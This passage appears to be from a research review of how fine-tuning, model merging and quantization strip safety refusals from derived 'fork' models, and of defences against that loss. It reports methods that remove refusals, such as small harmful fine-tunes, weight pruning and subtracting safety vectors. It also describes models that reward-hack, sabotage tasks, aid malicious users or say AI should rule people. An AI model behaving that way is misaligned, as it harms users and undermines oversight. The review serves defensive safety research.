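Safety training can make a model look safe by changing little more than the probability of the first token in its answers. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can reduce this product to zero by making the first token's probability zero, even if the probability of the rest stays at one. Normal training does little to prevent this. Human-written example answers rarely start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that a reward could penalize.

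Qi and colleagues also started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Although these models had no safety training, the harmful-compliance rate fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama-2 and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma.

On this account, a fork's safety training is most vulnerable at the start of the answer. A company that trains a model to begin immediately with code or a summary changes the probabilities that refusals depend on. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the gradients were largest and the predictions changed most at the first few tokens. Penalizing changes to those predictions prevented most of the loss of safety.

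However, the depth of safety training can vary between parents. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense, but reports a model trained to write an assessment and a decision before it responds. That model diverged from the unaligned version throughout the assessment, and most strongly near the decision. A fork of it might still refuse harmful requests after training that changed only the usual opening words, but could stop refusing if its maker trained it to skip the assessment.

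### A few directions, or a few weights

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one direction in these activations controlled refusal in each chat model tested. Suppressing it made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

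Later work has found more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusing tasks the model cannot do. Steering along any of the eleven, however, produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, which suggests a shared core. *Minionese* (2026), reviewing earlier studies, also describes separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model's activations can still mark a request as harmful when the model no longer refuses it.

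If the shared core matters most, a fork that has lost one kind of refusal will probably have lost others, and a fairly small test could reveal the loss. If the specific parts matter more, a fork might still refuse to help with weapons but agree to help with fraud, so the tester would have to cover each category separately.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas activations are temporary results computed with those weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat that matter for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. They scored every weight on both and selected those that ranked high for safety but not for general usefulness, about 3 per cent of the total. Deleting these weights raised the rate at which the models complied with harmful requests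 from zero to over 90 per cent, while scores on six ordinary tests stayed mostly intact.

Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights and found that this protected the model against only minor changes, perhaps because fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. A customer who verified that a fork had kept its parent's safety-critical weights would still not know whether it refused the requests its parent refused.

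### Routing between internal pathways

Guo and colleagues propose that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's representation of harm in place but breaks the connection between that representation and refusal. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including versions they had given extra safety training. Safety curvature was more concentrated than curvature for science questions, with the most sensitive direction accounting for 49 per cent of the curvature they measured, against 27 per cent. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, safety curvature in the final layer rose 11.2-fold, while curvature for science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

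They then translated the activations at each layer into predicted words. The signal for refusal still grew through the layers of the fine-tuned model, but the signal for compliance grew more. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusal. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model computes its next word almost directly from those activations, so copying them is close to copying the answer.

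Guo and colleagues' other evidence is that refusals are easy to restore. Ten safety examples undid the damage from 100 harmless ones, and in one version of Llama-3.1, starting the answer with a refusal reduced harmful compliance from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent. They infer that the fork retains its parent's knowledge of what to refuse. But Qi and colleagues got a similar drop in base models that had never had safety training, so starting with a refusal works whether or not any earlier safety training remains. The recovery from ten examples may be better evidence, but it needs a comparison with a base model given the same ten.

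If the routing account is right, a fork that has lost its refusals may be easy to repair. A fork could also be unsafe even if a probe shows that its activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Stock refusals as outliers

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trace the fragility to the wording that models learn. They collected answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests. The most common five-word opening began around 1 per cent of the answers to harmless requests but over 20 per cent of the answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3's answers to harmful requests began with the same few words. They argue that such a refusal is an outlier among the model's behaviours, a nearly constant output that depends little on the meaning of the request. Training can add it quickly, and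 later training can overwrite it just as quickly.

To test this, they trained models to answer harmful requests with a stock refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a safe reply written for the particular request. The models learned both fixed texts almost perfectly within about 100 steps. On a batch of four harmful requests, the gradient in Llama-3-8B's output layer had a size of 58.6 for the stock refusal, 54.4 for the unrelated sentence and 7.3 for the specific replies. Four requests is a small sample, and because the specific replies also differ in length and content, the comparison doesn't establish which property matters.

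If this account is right, safety training should last longer in forks of a parent that explains its refusals in varied language than in forks of one that repeats a formula. The evidence is mixed. After further training on harmless data, models taught with specific replies were safer than those taught blunt refusals, but they had also been safer beforehand. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harmful-compliance rate rose slightly more with specific replies (30 points) than with blunt refusals (26 points), but in two other pairings of model and training data it rose less with specific replies.

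### The case against a separate safety subspace

Several of these accounts assume that safety occupies some identifiable part of the model. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion weights and did not find one. They subtracted the base model's weights from those of the safety-trained model, and extracted the main directions of the difference. If these directions held safety in particular, harmful fine-tuning should have changed the weights along them more than training on mathematics did. To check, they computed

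*E* = ‖*P*Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where Δ is the change due to fine-tuning, *P*Δ is the part of it that lies along the chosen directions, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The share *E* was about the same for both kinds of training. Keeping only that part of a mathematics update improved mathematics more than a random part of equal size did, and keeping only that part of a harmful update made the model more harmful. The directions seem to be ones along which any training has a large effect.

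They also trained models on mathematics mixed with 20 per cent harmful examples and removed the supposed safety directions from the update. Harmfulness fell, but so did the gain in mathematics. On this evidence, a company could not filter the damage to safety out of its fork's update without losing some of the benefit.

This is compatible with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Ponkshe and colleagues point out that a direction that controls refusal in one fixed model may not be specific to safety and may change after fine-tuning. A developer who measured the refusal direction in the parent would have to measure it again in the fork.

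### Observations that would separate the accounts

Guo and colleagues tested whether safety loss requires conflicting gradients. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with safety, and the harmful-compliance rate still exceeded 52 per cent in every version. With random examples, it was between 63 and 83 per cent. Conflict therefore seems to affect how much safety a fork loses, but safety can be lost without it. However, they ranked the examples before training began. If the training path bends as Springer and colleagues propose, examples that conflicted little at the start could conflict more later, and checking this would require repeating the ranking during training.

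Springer and colleagues' argument depends on safety-trained models having sharp curvature in a few directions. But Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training reduced the curvature about a hundredfold across most layers, and that it rose again in the final layers only after harmless fine-tuning. If the parent is that flat, an expansion around its weights may badly underestimate the damage, because the curvature changes during fine-tuning. Measuring both curvature and refusals at many points in one fine-tuning run would show whether sharp curvature comes before the loss of refusals or appears along with it.

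Under both the shallow and outlier accounts, stock refusals should be fragile, so a useful experiment would vary the wording and depth of safety training separately. Researchers could train one parent to give varied, specific refusals that affect only the opening of its answers, and another to give a fixed refusal even halfway through a harmful answer. If the first parent's forks kept more of their refusals, this would favour the outlier account. If the second parent's forks did, it would favour the shallow account.

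Wei et al. and Ponkshe et al. disagree partly because they looked for different things. Wei et al. excluded weights that also matter for ordinary tasks, while Ponkshe et al. took the largest changes from safety training without excluding anything. Someone could apply Wei et al.'s selection to Ponkshe et al.'s five models and remove only the part of each fine-tuning update that falls on the selected weights. If this preserved both the refusals and the new skill, safety would be more separable than Ponkshe et al. concluded. That seems unlikely, because freezing failed in Llama-2.

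## Fine-tuning experiments: how much safety training survives

The theories differ on why a fork stops refusing, but anyone with the parent's weights can measure how much less often it refuses by testing the parent, fine-tuning it, and giving the fork the same test. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) made this design well known, and researchers still reuse its training data and test questions.

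### The 2023 experiment

"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" reports experiments on Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. The test had 330 harmful requests, thirty in each of eleven categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmful-compliance rate counted only answers that scored 5, so it left out partial help. The system prompt for each data set stayed the same before and after training, so a change of prompt can't explain any change in the results.

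Fine-tuning on explicitly harmful data removed most refusals almost at once. After five passes over 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the rate of harmful responses rose from 1.8 to 91.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 80.0 per cent for Llama-2. Ten such examples raised it to 88.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of less than 20 cents, and to 50.0 per cent for Llama-2, after five updates to its weights. Another ten examples contained nothing harmful but trained the models to put obedience first. They raised the rate from zero to as much as 87.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 per cent for Llama-2, and none of the moderation tools tested flagged these examples.

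Most companies that make forks have no such intentions, so the results for harmless data matter more to their customers. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct adds images. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate, in per cent, before and after one pass of fine-tuning on each dataset.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
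|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0 | 18.8 |

Llama-2 gave full help on one of 330 harmful requests before training on Alpaca and on 53 afterward. The fork still withheld full help on most requests, but a customer who relied on the parent's figure would underestimate the rate by a factor of about fifty. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories, so a test with few such requests would understate the decline in safety. Higher learning rates and smaller batches than Meta recommends generally made the decline worse.

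### How far to trust one measurement

Other researchers have since found the same kind of loss after harmless training in newer parents, including Llama-3.1-8B and a later Mistral-7B, according to the review in Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. The earlier studies disagreed on whether longer training makes the loss worse, and most had run each experiment only once, so Fraser and colleagues ran each of theirs with five random seeds. They used low-rank adapters to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 14,624 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Together with a further set of runs described below, this gave them 150 versions to test on the 440 harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark.

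Compliance rose substantially in every case, and extra passes either raised it further or left it unchanged. The size of the rise was much less certain. After four passes over Dolly, Llama forks fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another, a difference of about 40 requests between forks that a company would regard as the same product. With random sampling, which is usual in practice, repeated tests of a single fork also varied more than repeated tests of its parent. A company that compares two training recipes using one run of each could easily pick the worse one.

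These results may not measure lost safety training. Fraser and colleagues describe both parents as instruction-tuned, but their paper links to versions without "Instruct" in the name, which is how Meta and Mistral label models that have had only pretraining. If they used those versions, the parents had little safety training to lose, and the rise in compliance may mostly reflect a model learning to follow instructions of any kind. The variation between seeds is informative either way.

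The further runs used the same questions but replaced the answers with ones the Llama parent had written. Training on these damaged safety far less, and after one pass over the Dolly questions the fork was slightly safer than its parent. The adapters and the compression were the same in both cases, so new content in the answers seems to cause most of the damage. A company might limit the damage by having the parent rewrite the training answers, though only for tasks the parent can already do.

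Compliance rates also don't measure how harmful the answers are. Fraser and colleagues used a separate tool to score the toxicity of the models' responses to requests for hate speech. When the models complied, the Mistral fork's responses became more toxic, while the Llama fork's changed little, even though the Llama fork fulfilled more requests.

### Which harmless examples do the damage

If the content of the data matters, a company could try to find the dangerous examples before training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, give every example a score for this purpose. They first train one copy of the model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones, and record the directions *D* and *S* in which the weights moved. For a new example, they compute the change Δ that one training step on it would make, and take

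score = Σ [cos(Δ, *D*) − cos(Δ, *S*)]

where the sum runs over the weight matrices and cos is 1 for two changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A high score means that the example pushes the weights towards the harmful copy.

They then formed groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest, and trained a separate fork on each. For Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the harmful-compliance rates of the five forks were 71.27, 29.45, 10.18, 7.27 and 2.55 per cent, although all five groups came from the same harmless collection. The range for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was even wider, from 79.82 to 4.73 per cent. A company can therefore learn little about the effect of its own data from an average figure for harmless fine-tuning, like those from 2023.

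Wang and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, ranking the examples with an existing model that rates the safety of an answer. The average gap between the riskiest and safest groups was 43.76 points, fairly close to the 49.86 for their own score, but the simpler method often put the middle groups in the wrong order. A company that removed high-scoring examples would have to check how much task performance it lost, since some of those examples may be among the most useful.

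Wang and colleagues also tracked Qwen3-8B during training. At first, its weights moved quickly towards those of the harmful copy, while safety fell only moderately. Most of the collapse came later, when the weights were moving more slowly. Springer and colleagues' theory predicts that safety will fall slowly at first and then rapidly, but this experiment didn't measure the curvature that their explanation depends on.

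Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose similarity between the company's data and the parent's safety-training data as a different warning sign. Developers rarely publish their safety-training data, so the researchers built three parents from the base version of Llama-2-7B. They gave each parent 5,000 safety examples that were either similar to the later task, dissimilar to it or randomly chosen. All three complied with harmful requests at nearly the same rate, around 7 per cent. After training on Alpaca, the rate was 44.67 per cent for the parent with similar safety data and 39.67 per cent for the parent with dissimilar data.

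The paper's headline figure is a difference of 10.33 points, but this matches a comparison in which the fine-tuning data also included safety examples. Without that defence the gap is 5 points, smaller than the gap Fraser and colleagues found between random seeds. With only 1,000 safety examples, the random selection did worst. The amount of safety data had a clearer effect, because a parent trained on all 7,700 or so examples ended at 32.33 per cent, better than any of the selections. Similarity may well matter, but this is fairly weak evidence that it does. The maker of a fork usually can't compute similarity either, because it has never seen the parent's safety data.

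In the same study, the parent with the most safety data was also fine-tuned on 100 harmless Alpaca questions that ask for lists. Its harmful-compliance rate rose from 3.33 to 69.67 per cent, more than twice the rate after training on 52,000 Alpaca examples. A small, uniform data set can evidently do more damage than a large, varied one, and small, uniform data sets are common in commercial fine-tuning.

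### Reinforcement learning and reasoning training

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, whereas Composer 2 owed much of its coding ability to reinforcement learning. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that reinforcement learning can leave safety intact if a program can check the answers, as it can for a sum or a piece of code. The training they analyse maximizes

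average reward − β × KL(fork ‖ parent)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' answers and β sets the penalty for departing from the parent. If the parent gives a certain kind of answer *r* with probability *p*(*r*), and such answers succeed with probability *g*(*r*), the best possible fork gives them with a probability proportional to

*p*(*r*) × exp(*g*(*r*)/β)

Suppose the parent answers a request safely 90 per cent of the time, and β is 0.5. If neither safe nor unsafe answers earn a reward, the split doesn't change. If unsafe answers always earned a reward of 1 and safe ones never did, the unsafe share would rise from 10 to about 45 per cent. In general, safety changes only to the extent that it is correlated with reward. A program that checks sums gives no reward for helping with a weapon, so on this argument the refusals should survive.

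The proof treats each request separately and assumes that training on mathematics doesn't change the answers to other requests. In a real model the same weights produce every answer, which is why harmless supervised training can damage refusals. The argument therefore needs experimental support. Cho and colleagues tested forks of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion weights on 1,418 harmful requests, and report that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code maintained or improved safety. This is encouraging for makers of coding products. But some of the parents were base models with little safety training to lose, and the supervised forks in the comparison were finished models that other groups had trained on different data. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the data.

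*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) examines Qwen and Llama models trained through reinforcement learning to use a search engine. Given a harmful request, the models still tended to deflect it into harmless queries. When the testers triggered a search before the models could refuse, they made a series of unsafe searches, and their queries were up to 68.6 per cent less safe than those of their parents. This fits the theory that refusals depend on the first few words of an answer. Adding a reward penalty based on how far the model's activations moved in a harmful direction restored the parent's level of safety without reducing accuracy on the task.

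This is probably the closest published experiment to Composer 2, which also learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. A programming agent often begins by reading files or running commands, so its first output may be a tool call, which leaves no natural place for a refusal. The search study forced a tool call, while Cho and colleagues asked the model plain questions, so both results can be correct, and a fork could pass a test that uses plain questions but fail one that forces a tool call.

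Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out its thinking before it answers, can also weaken refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after harmless training of this kind, models reasoned their way into complying with harmful requests without being given a jailbreak, for example by concluding that a request was less harmful than it looked. A small amount of training on reasoning about safety largely fixed the problem and preserved the reasoning ability, but a company has to check for the problem to know that it needs the fix.

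### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to insert security flaws into code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on many unrelated questions, as Fraser and colleagues recount in their review, and Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. Some of the models gave malicious advice in ordinary conversation or declared that AI should rule over people. The effect was inconsistent, and the same fork would answer many other questions normally.

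In one control experiment, the training examples contained insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, and the broad change did not appear. The change seems to depend on the model learning to act against the user, not on flawed code alone. A company that trains its fork on good code, or rewards code that works, is doing something quite different from these experiments.

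The risk is more plausible when a model learns to cheat. In a study Anthropic reported in November 2025, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users in tests. The researchers had first given it knowledge of the cheats, so the study does not show how often this would happen by accident. Later safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but problems remained when it worked as an agent.

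There is no evidence that the reward hacking in Composer 2.5 changed the model's behaviour elsewhere. But a standard refusal test could miss such a change, because it uses harmful requests, and a model with emergent misalignment can volunteer harmful advice or sabotage a task when the request is innocent. A tester would need to give the model open-ended questions and realistic programming tasks, and read what it did with them.

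### What the maker of a fork can do

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes safety examples into the company's own training data. Qi and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Adding 500 safety examples to Alpaca lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, still well above the parent's 5.5, and adding 1,000 did no better. Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones lowered the rate from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. The researchers concluded that replay helps but leaves the fork less safe than its parent.

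More recent versions of replay do much better. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat safety as the first of two tasks that a model learns in sequence, and borrow methods from continual learning, the field that studies how to prevent the second task from erasing the first. In dark experience replay, their most reliable method, the company stores some harmful requests *x* together with the safe parent's raw scores *z* for the next tokens. During training it minimizes

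task loss + λ × average of ‖*f*(*x*) − *z*‖²

where *f*(*x*) are the fork's scores and λ sets the weight of the safety term. Raw scores contain more information than the text of a refusal, since they also record how likely the parent thought every other word was. The maker of a fork can compute them from the parent's weights without access to the parent's original safety data.

Alssum and colleagues safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, with and without harmful examples added. The over-refusal figures in the last column come from the runs with 10 per cent harmful data. All figures are percentages.

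| Method | Harmful compliance, clean data | With 10% harmful data | With 30% harmful data | Mathematics score, clean data | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 84.8 | 24.8 | 1.3 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 22.0 | 14.4 |
| Lisa (alternates between safety and task data) | 0 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 2.7 | 59.9 | 20.4 | 3.0 |

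Dark experience replay kept compliance low even when nearly a third of the training data was harmful, and 50 stored examples worked almost as well as 250. It lowered the mathematics score by 2.8 points, about a ninth, and the fork wrongly refused one in seven harmless requests on the over-refusal benchmarks. Those requests are chosen to look harmful, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals, but a company that sells security software might find the refusal rate unacceptable.

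Learning without forgetting needs no safety examples. It penalizes changes in the model's final activations on the company's own data, and it caused far less over-refusal. But it failed badly once harmful examples reached 20 per cent of the data, so it suits a company that is confident its data is clean. Elastic weight consolidation, which keeps the weights that matter most for safety close to their original values, left the harmful-compliance rate at 44.8 per cent after the mathematics training. When the task was coding, it reduced the coding score from 20.7 to 8.5. Wei and colleagues also got disappointing results when they froze safety-critical weights. Protecting the parent's behaviour now seems to work better than protecting particular weights.

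Another approach constrains each training step. Zhang and colleagues, who found that the gradients of safety and task examples often conflict, compute the gradient of a single safety example at every step. If it conflicts with the task gradient *G*, they replace *G* with

*G* − *UU*ᵀ*G*

where the columns of *U* are the main directions of the safety gradient. This removes the part of the step that lies along those directions and leaves the rest.

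After five passes of training on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 97.4 per cent of harmful requests under ordinary fine-tuning and none under the constrained version. Constrained fine-tuning gave a mathematics score of 84.7 per cent, compared with 84.9 for ordinary fine-tuning, and took 1.61 GPU-hours instead of 1.26. For forks trained on database queries, the most effective jailbreak for this model succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time against the constrained fork, compared with 100 per cent against the ordinary fork and 73.5 per cent against the parent.

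The method only removes harmful parts of an update, so it should at best keep the parent's level of safety, yet Mistral-7B went from 23.6 per cent to 1.8 per cent after training on harmless mathematics. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to task updates that happen to strengthen refusals. The forks may instead refuse too much in general, and the main results include no over-refusal test that would settle the question. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that removing supposed safety directions from a finished update reduced the gain in mathematics. Removing them step by step may work better, but an independent group should repeat the experiment before a company relies on the method.

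A company that hosts its own fork can also use backdoor-enhanced alignment, in which the safety examples contain a secret phrase that the company adds to every prompt when customers use the product. Hsiung and colleagues tried this on their parent model with the most safety data. After training on Alpaca, the harmful-compliance rate was 3.67 per cent, compared with 32.33 per cent without the method. The protection depends on the company's servers adding the phrase, so anyone who obtained the weights alone would get a less safe model.

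### What the parent's developer can build in

All of those methods work only if whoever makes the fork cooperates. The parent's developer can instead try to train a model that keeps its refusals however it is later modified, which researchers call tamper-resistant training. Zhang and colleagues included two such methods in their comparison on mathematics and harmful examples. Vaccine trains the parent to withstand small disturbances to its internal representations, and RepNoise is meant to scramble the representations that harmful answers would need. Vaccine reduced the harmful-compliance rate from 97.4 per cent to 27.4 per cent, and RepNoise reduced it to 35.2 per cent. The best of the methods that act during fine-tuning did much better, and Vaccine also lowered the score on a broad knowledge test from 69.2 to 63.0 per cent. The comparison used only five passes of fine-tuning, and anyone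 who has the weights can train for longer.

Filtering the pretraining data keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, so the protection does not depend on refusals. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from the data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such texts, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. They showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities. A fork of such a parent should keep this protection through any ordinary commercial fine-tuning, because training on tax forms or code does not supply the missing biology.

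The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a fork with a search tool may regain access to some of what was filtered out of the parent's training data. Filtering is also better suited to harms that depend on specialized knowledge. It can do very little about fraud or harassment, because the knowledge they require is spread through ordinary text.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove its refusals. It removed them itself, using reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and then trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach the level it calls "High" in either area. The threshold is the company's own, and the conclusion applies to the training methods and tools of 2025. Within those limits,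 the test gives useful information about the worst that a fork could do, but it did not measure how many refusals an ordinary commercial fork would keep.

### From small models to commercial forks

Most of the models in these experiments have between 1 and 8 billion weights, whereas Kimi K2.5, the parent of Composer 2, has 1.04 trillion. Large models can also lose their refusals, but the evidence for this comes mainly from deliberate attacks. Fraser and colleagues cite one study in which Llama-2-Chat models of up to 70 billion weights went from refusing every unsafe instruction to refusing about 1 per cent, and another in which fine-tuning on 340 harmful examples removed GPT-4's safeguards.

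There is only suggestive evidence on how model size affects the loss of safety training when the fine-tuning data is harmless. Wang and colleagues used risk scores from Qwen3-8B to choose data for larger models. Fine-tuning on the riskiest group produced a harmful-compliance rate of 55.09 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter model and 28.91 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter one. Larger models may be more robust, or the scores may fit them less well because they came from a smaller model. Two sizes are too few to extrapolate to a model thirty times larger.

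Commercial forks can also get more training than the models in these studies, which probably weakens the parent's safety training further. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on database queries, its harmful-compliance rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 28.5 per cent after five passes and 45.0 per cent after twenty. Cursor put about three times as much compute into Composer 2 as Moonshot had put into the parent, a far longer run than any in these studies.

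The quality of the parent's safety training may matter more than either. Zhang and colleagues and Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same collection of school mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues started from Meta's finished Llama-3.1 and measured 7.6 per cent harmful compliance after fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues started from a Llama-2 that they had safety-trained on 10,000 examples, and measured 66.0 per cent. The parents may account for only part of the gap, because the test questions, judges and training settings also differed. Still, experiments on parents that researchers safety-trained themselves could well exaggerate what happens to a commercial one. None of these studies used a parent as large as Kimi K2.5, though a group with enough hardware could train that model on code with reinforcement learning and test its refusals along the way.

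## Experiments with merged, compressed and recombined models

Merging and quantization change a parent model's weights without training. A company can also keep the weights and add a vision encoder or a second model, or change the chat template. These changes can alter what the product refuses, even though most of them involve no training data that could be screened for risky examples.

### Merging

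A merge starts from one model's weights and adds weighted changes from others:

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ

Here θ₀ is the starting model's weights and θ is the merged model's weights. Each τᵢ, called a task vector, is the *i*th contributing model's weights minus θ₀. The number λᵢ sets how much of that difference to add.

If the starting model has had no safety training, the merged model's refusals come from one of the task vectors, and merging can weaken them. Suppose a single weight *w* controls refusals, and it is 0 in the starting model, 2 after safety training and −0.2 in a mathematics model trained from the same starting model. Averaging the two trained models (λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.5) gives *w* = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.9. If the log-odds of refusing a harmful request are 3*w* − 3, the safety-trained model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and the merged model refuses 43 per cent. If the company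 instead adds both changes in full (λ₁ = λ₂ = 1), *w* is 1.8 and the merged model refuses 92 per cent.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured dilution in real models by merging the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B back towards their base versions. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell as the share of base weights grew, and levelled off near the base models' scores. Hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge adds no risk for the public, because anyone can already download the base model. That argument is fair, but it doesn't address the risk to a customer who was relying on the instruction-tuned version's refusals.

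Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* that using simple methods to merge specialist models into a safety-trained one made it less safe. To find out when this happens, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merged models in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They used three safety-trained parents as θ₀, four merging methods and five values of λ. One contributing model had been trained on harmless mathematics, and the other was an "uncensored" model whose maker had removed its refusals. The table gives harmful-compliance rates on 400 requests, in per cent.

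| Parent | Parent alone | Merged with mathematics model | Merged with uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | As low as 9 | Up to 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | As low as 7 | Up to 54 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 | 51 to 65 | 51 to 65 |

The apparent improvement from mathematics is mostly an artefact of how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. The choice of merging method made little difference (at most 3.5 points), so a company would do better to vet the contributing models than to look for a safer algorithm. Ma and colleagues conclude that parents with strong safety training stay safe after a harmless merge and those with weak safety training don't, but Mistral is their only example of a weakly trained parent.

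The low rates for Qwen apply only to plain requests. When the testers tried six published jailbreaks on each request, mathematics merges of Qwen fulfilled 66 to 76 per cent of the requests and those of Llama 22 to 24 per cent. A merge of Gemma-2-9B fulfilled 2 per cent of plain requests and 60 per cent with jailbreaks, but the unmerged Gemma fulfilled 64 per cent with jailbreaks. The merge had apparently inherited a weakness that plain requests did not reveal in either model.

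Dilution can also help preserve safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merges a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which shrinks all the changes fine-tuning made, including any that damaged refusals. The paper reports that safety suffered less while task performance still improved. *AlignMerge* (2025) instead constrains the merge to stay close to a safety-trained model. It reports that simple merging sometimes produced borderline answers that drifted from that model's behaviour without triggering toxicity classifiers.

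Ma and colleagues tried to remove only the harmful part of a task vector. They estimated refusal directions by comparing each parent with a copy whose refusal direction had been deleted, then removed the part of the task vector that lay along those directions. For Qwen merged with the uncensored model, this lowered harmful compliance from 46 to 18 per cent and left the mathematics score unchanged. The method failed on a contributing model that had lost its refusals through fine-tuning (47 per cent before, 45 after), because almost none of that model's task vector lay along the estimated directions. Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety subspace, which suggests that this limitation may be hard to overcome.

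*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same arithmetic can be used to remove safety on purpose, because subtracting the change made by safety training can recover an unsafe version of the model. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) found that models that each refuse harmful requests can merge into one with a harmful-response rate of up to 85.4 per cent, so vetting each contributing model separately doesn't fully protect a company.

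### Quantization

Rounding changes almost every weight slightly, and the usual methods don't take refusals into account. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared compressed versions of six models with the originals or the most precise version available. Formats whose names begin with Q belong to GGUF, a file type popular for running models on personal computers, and the digit after the Q is the approximate number of bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round.

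| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusal rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 |

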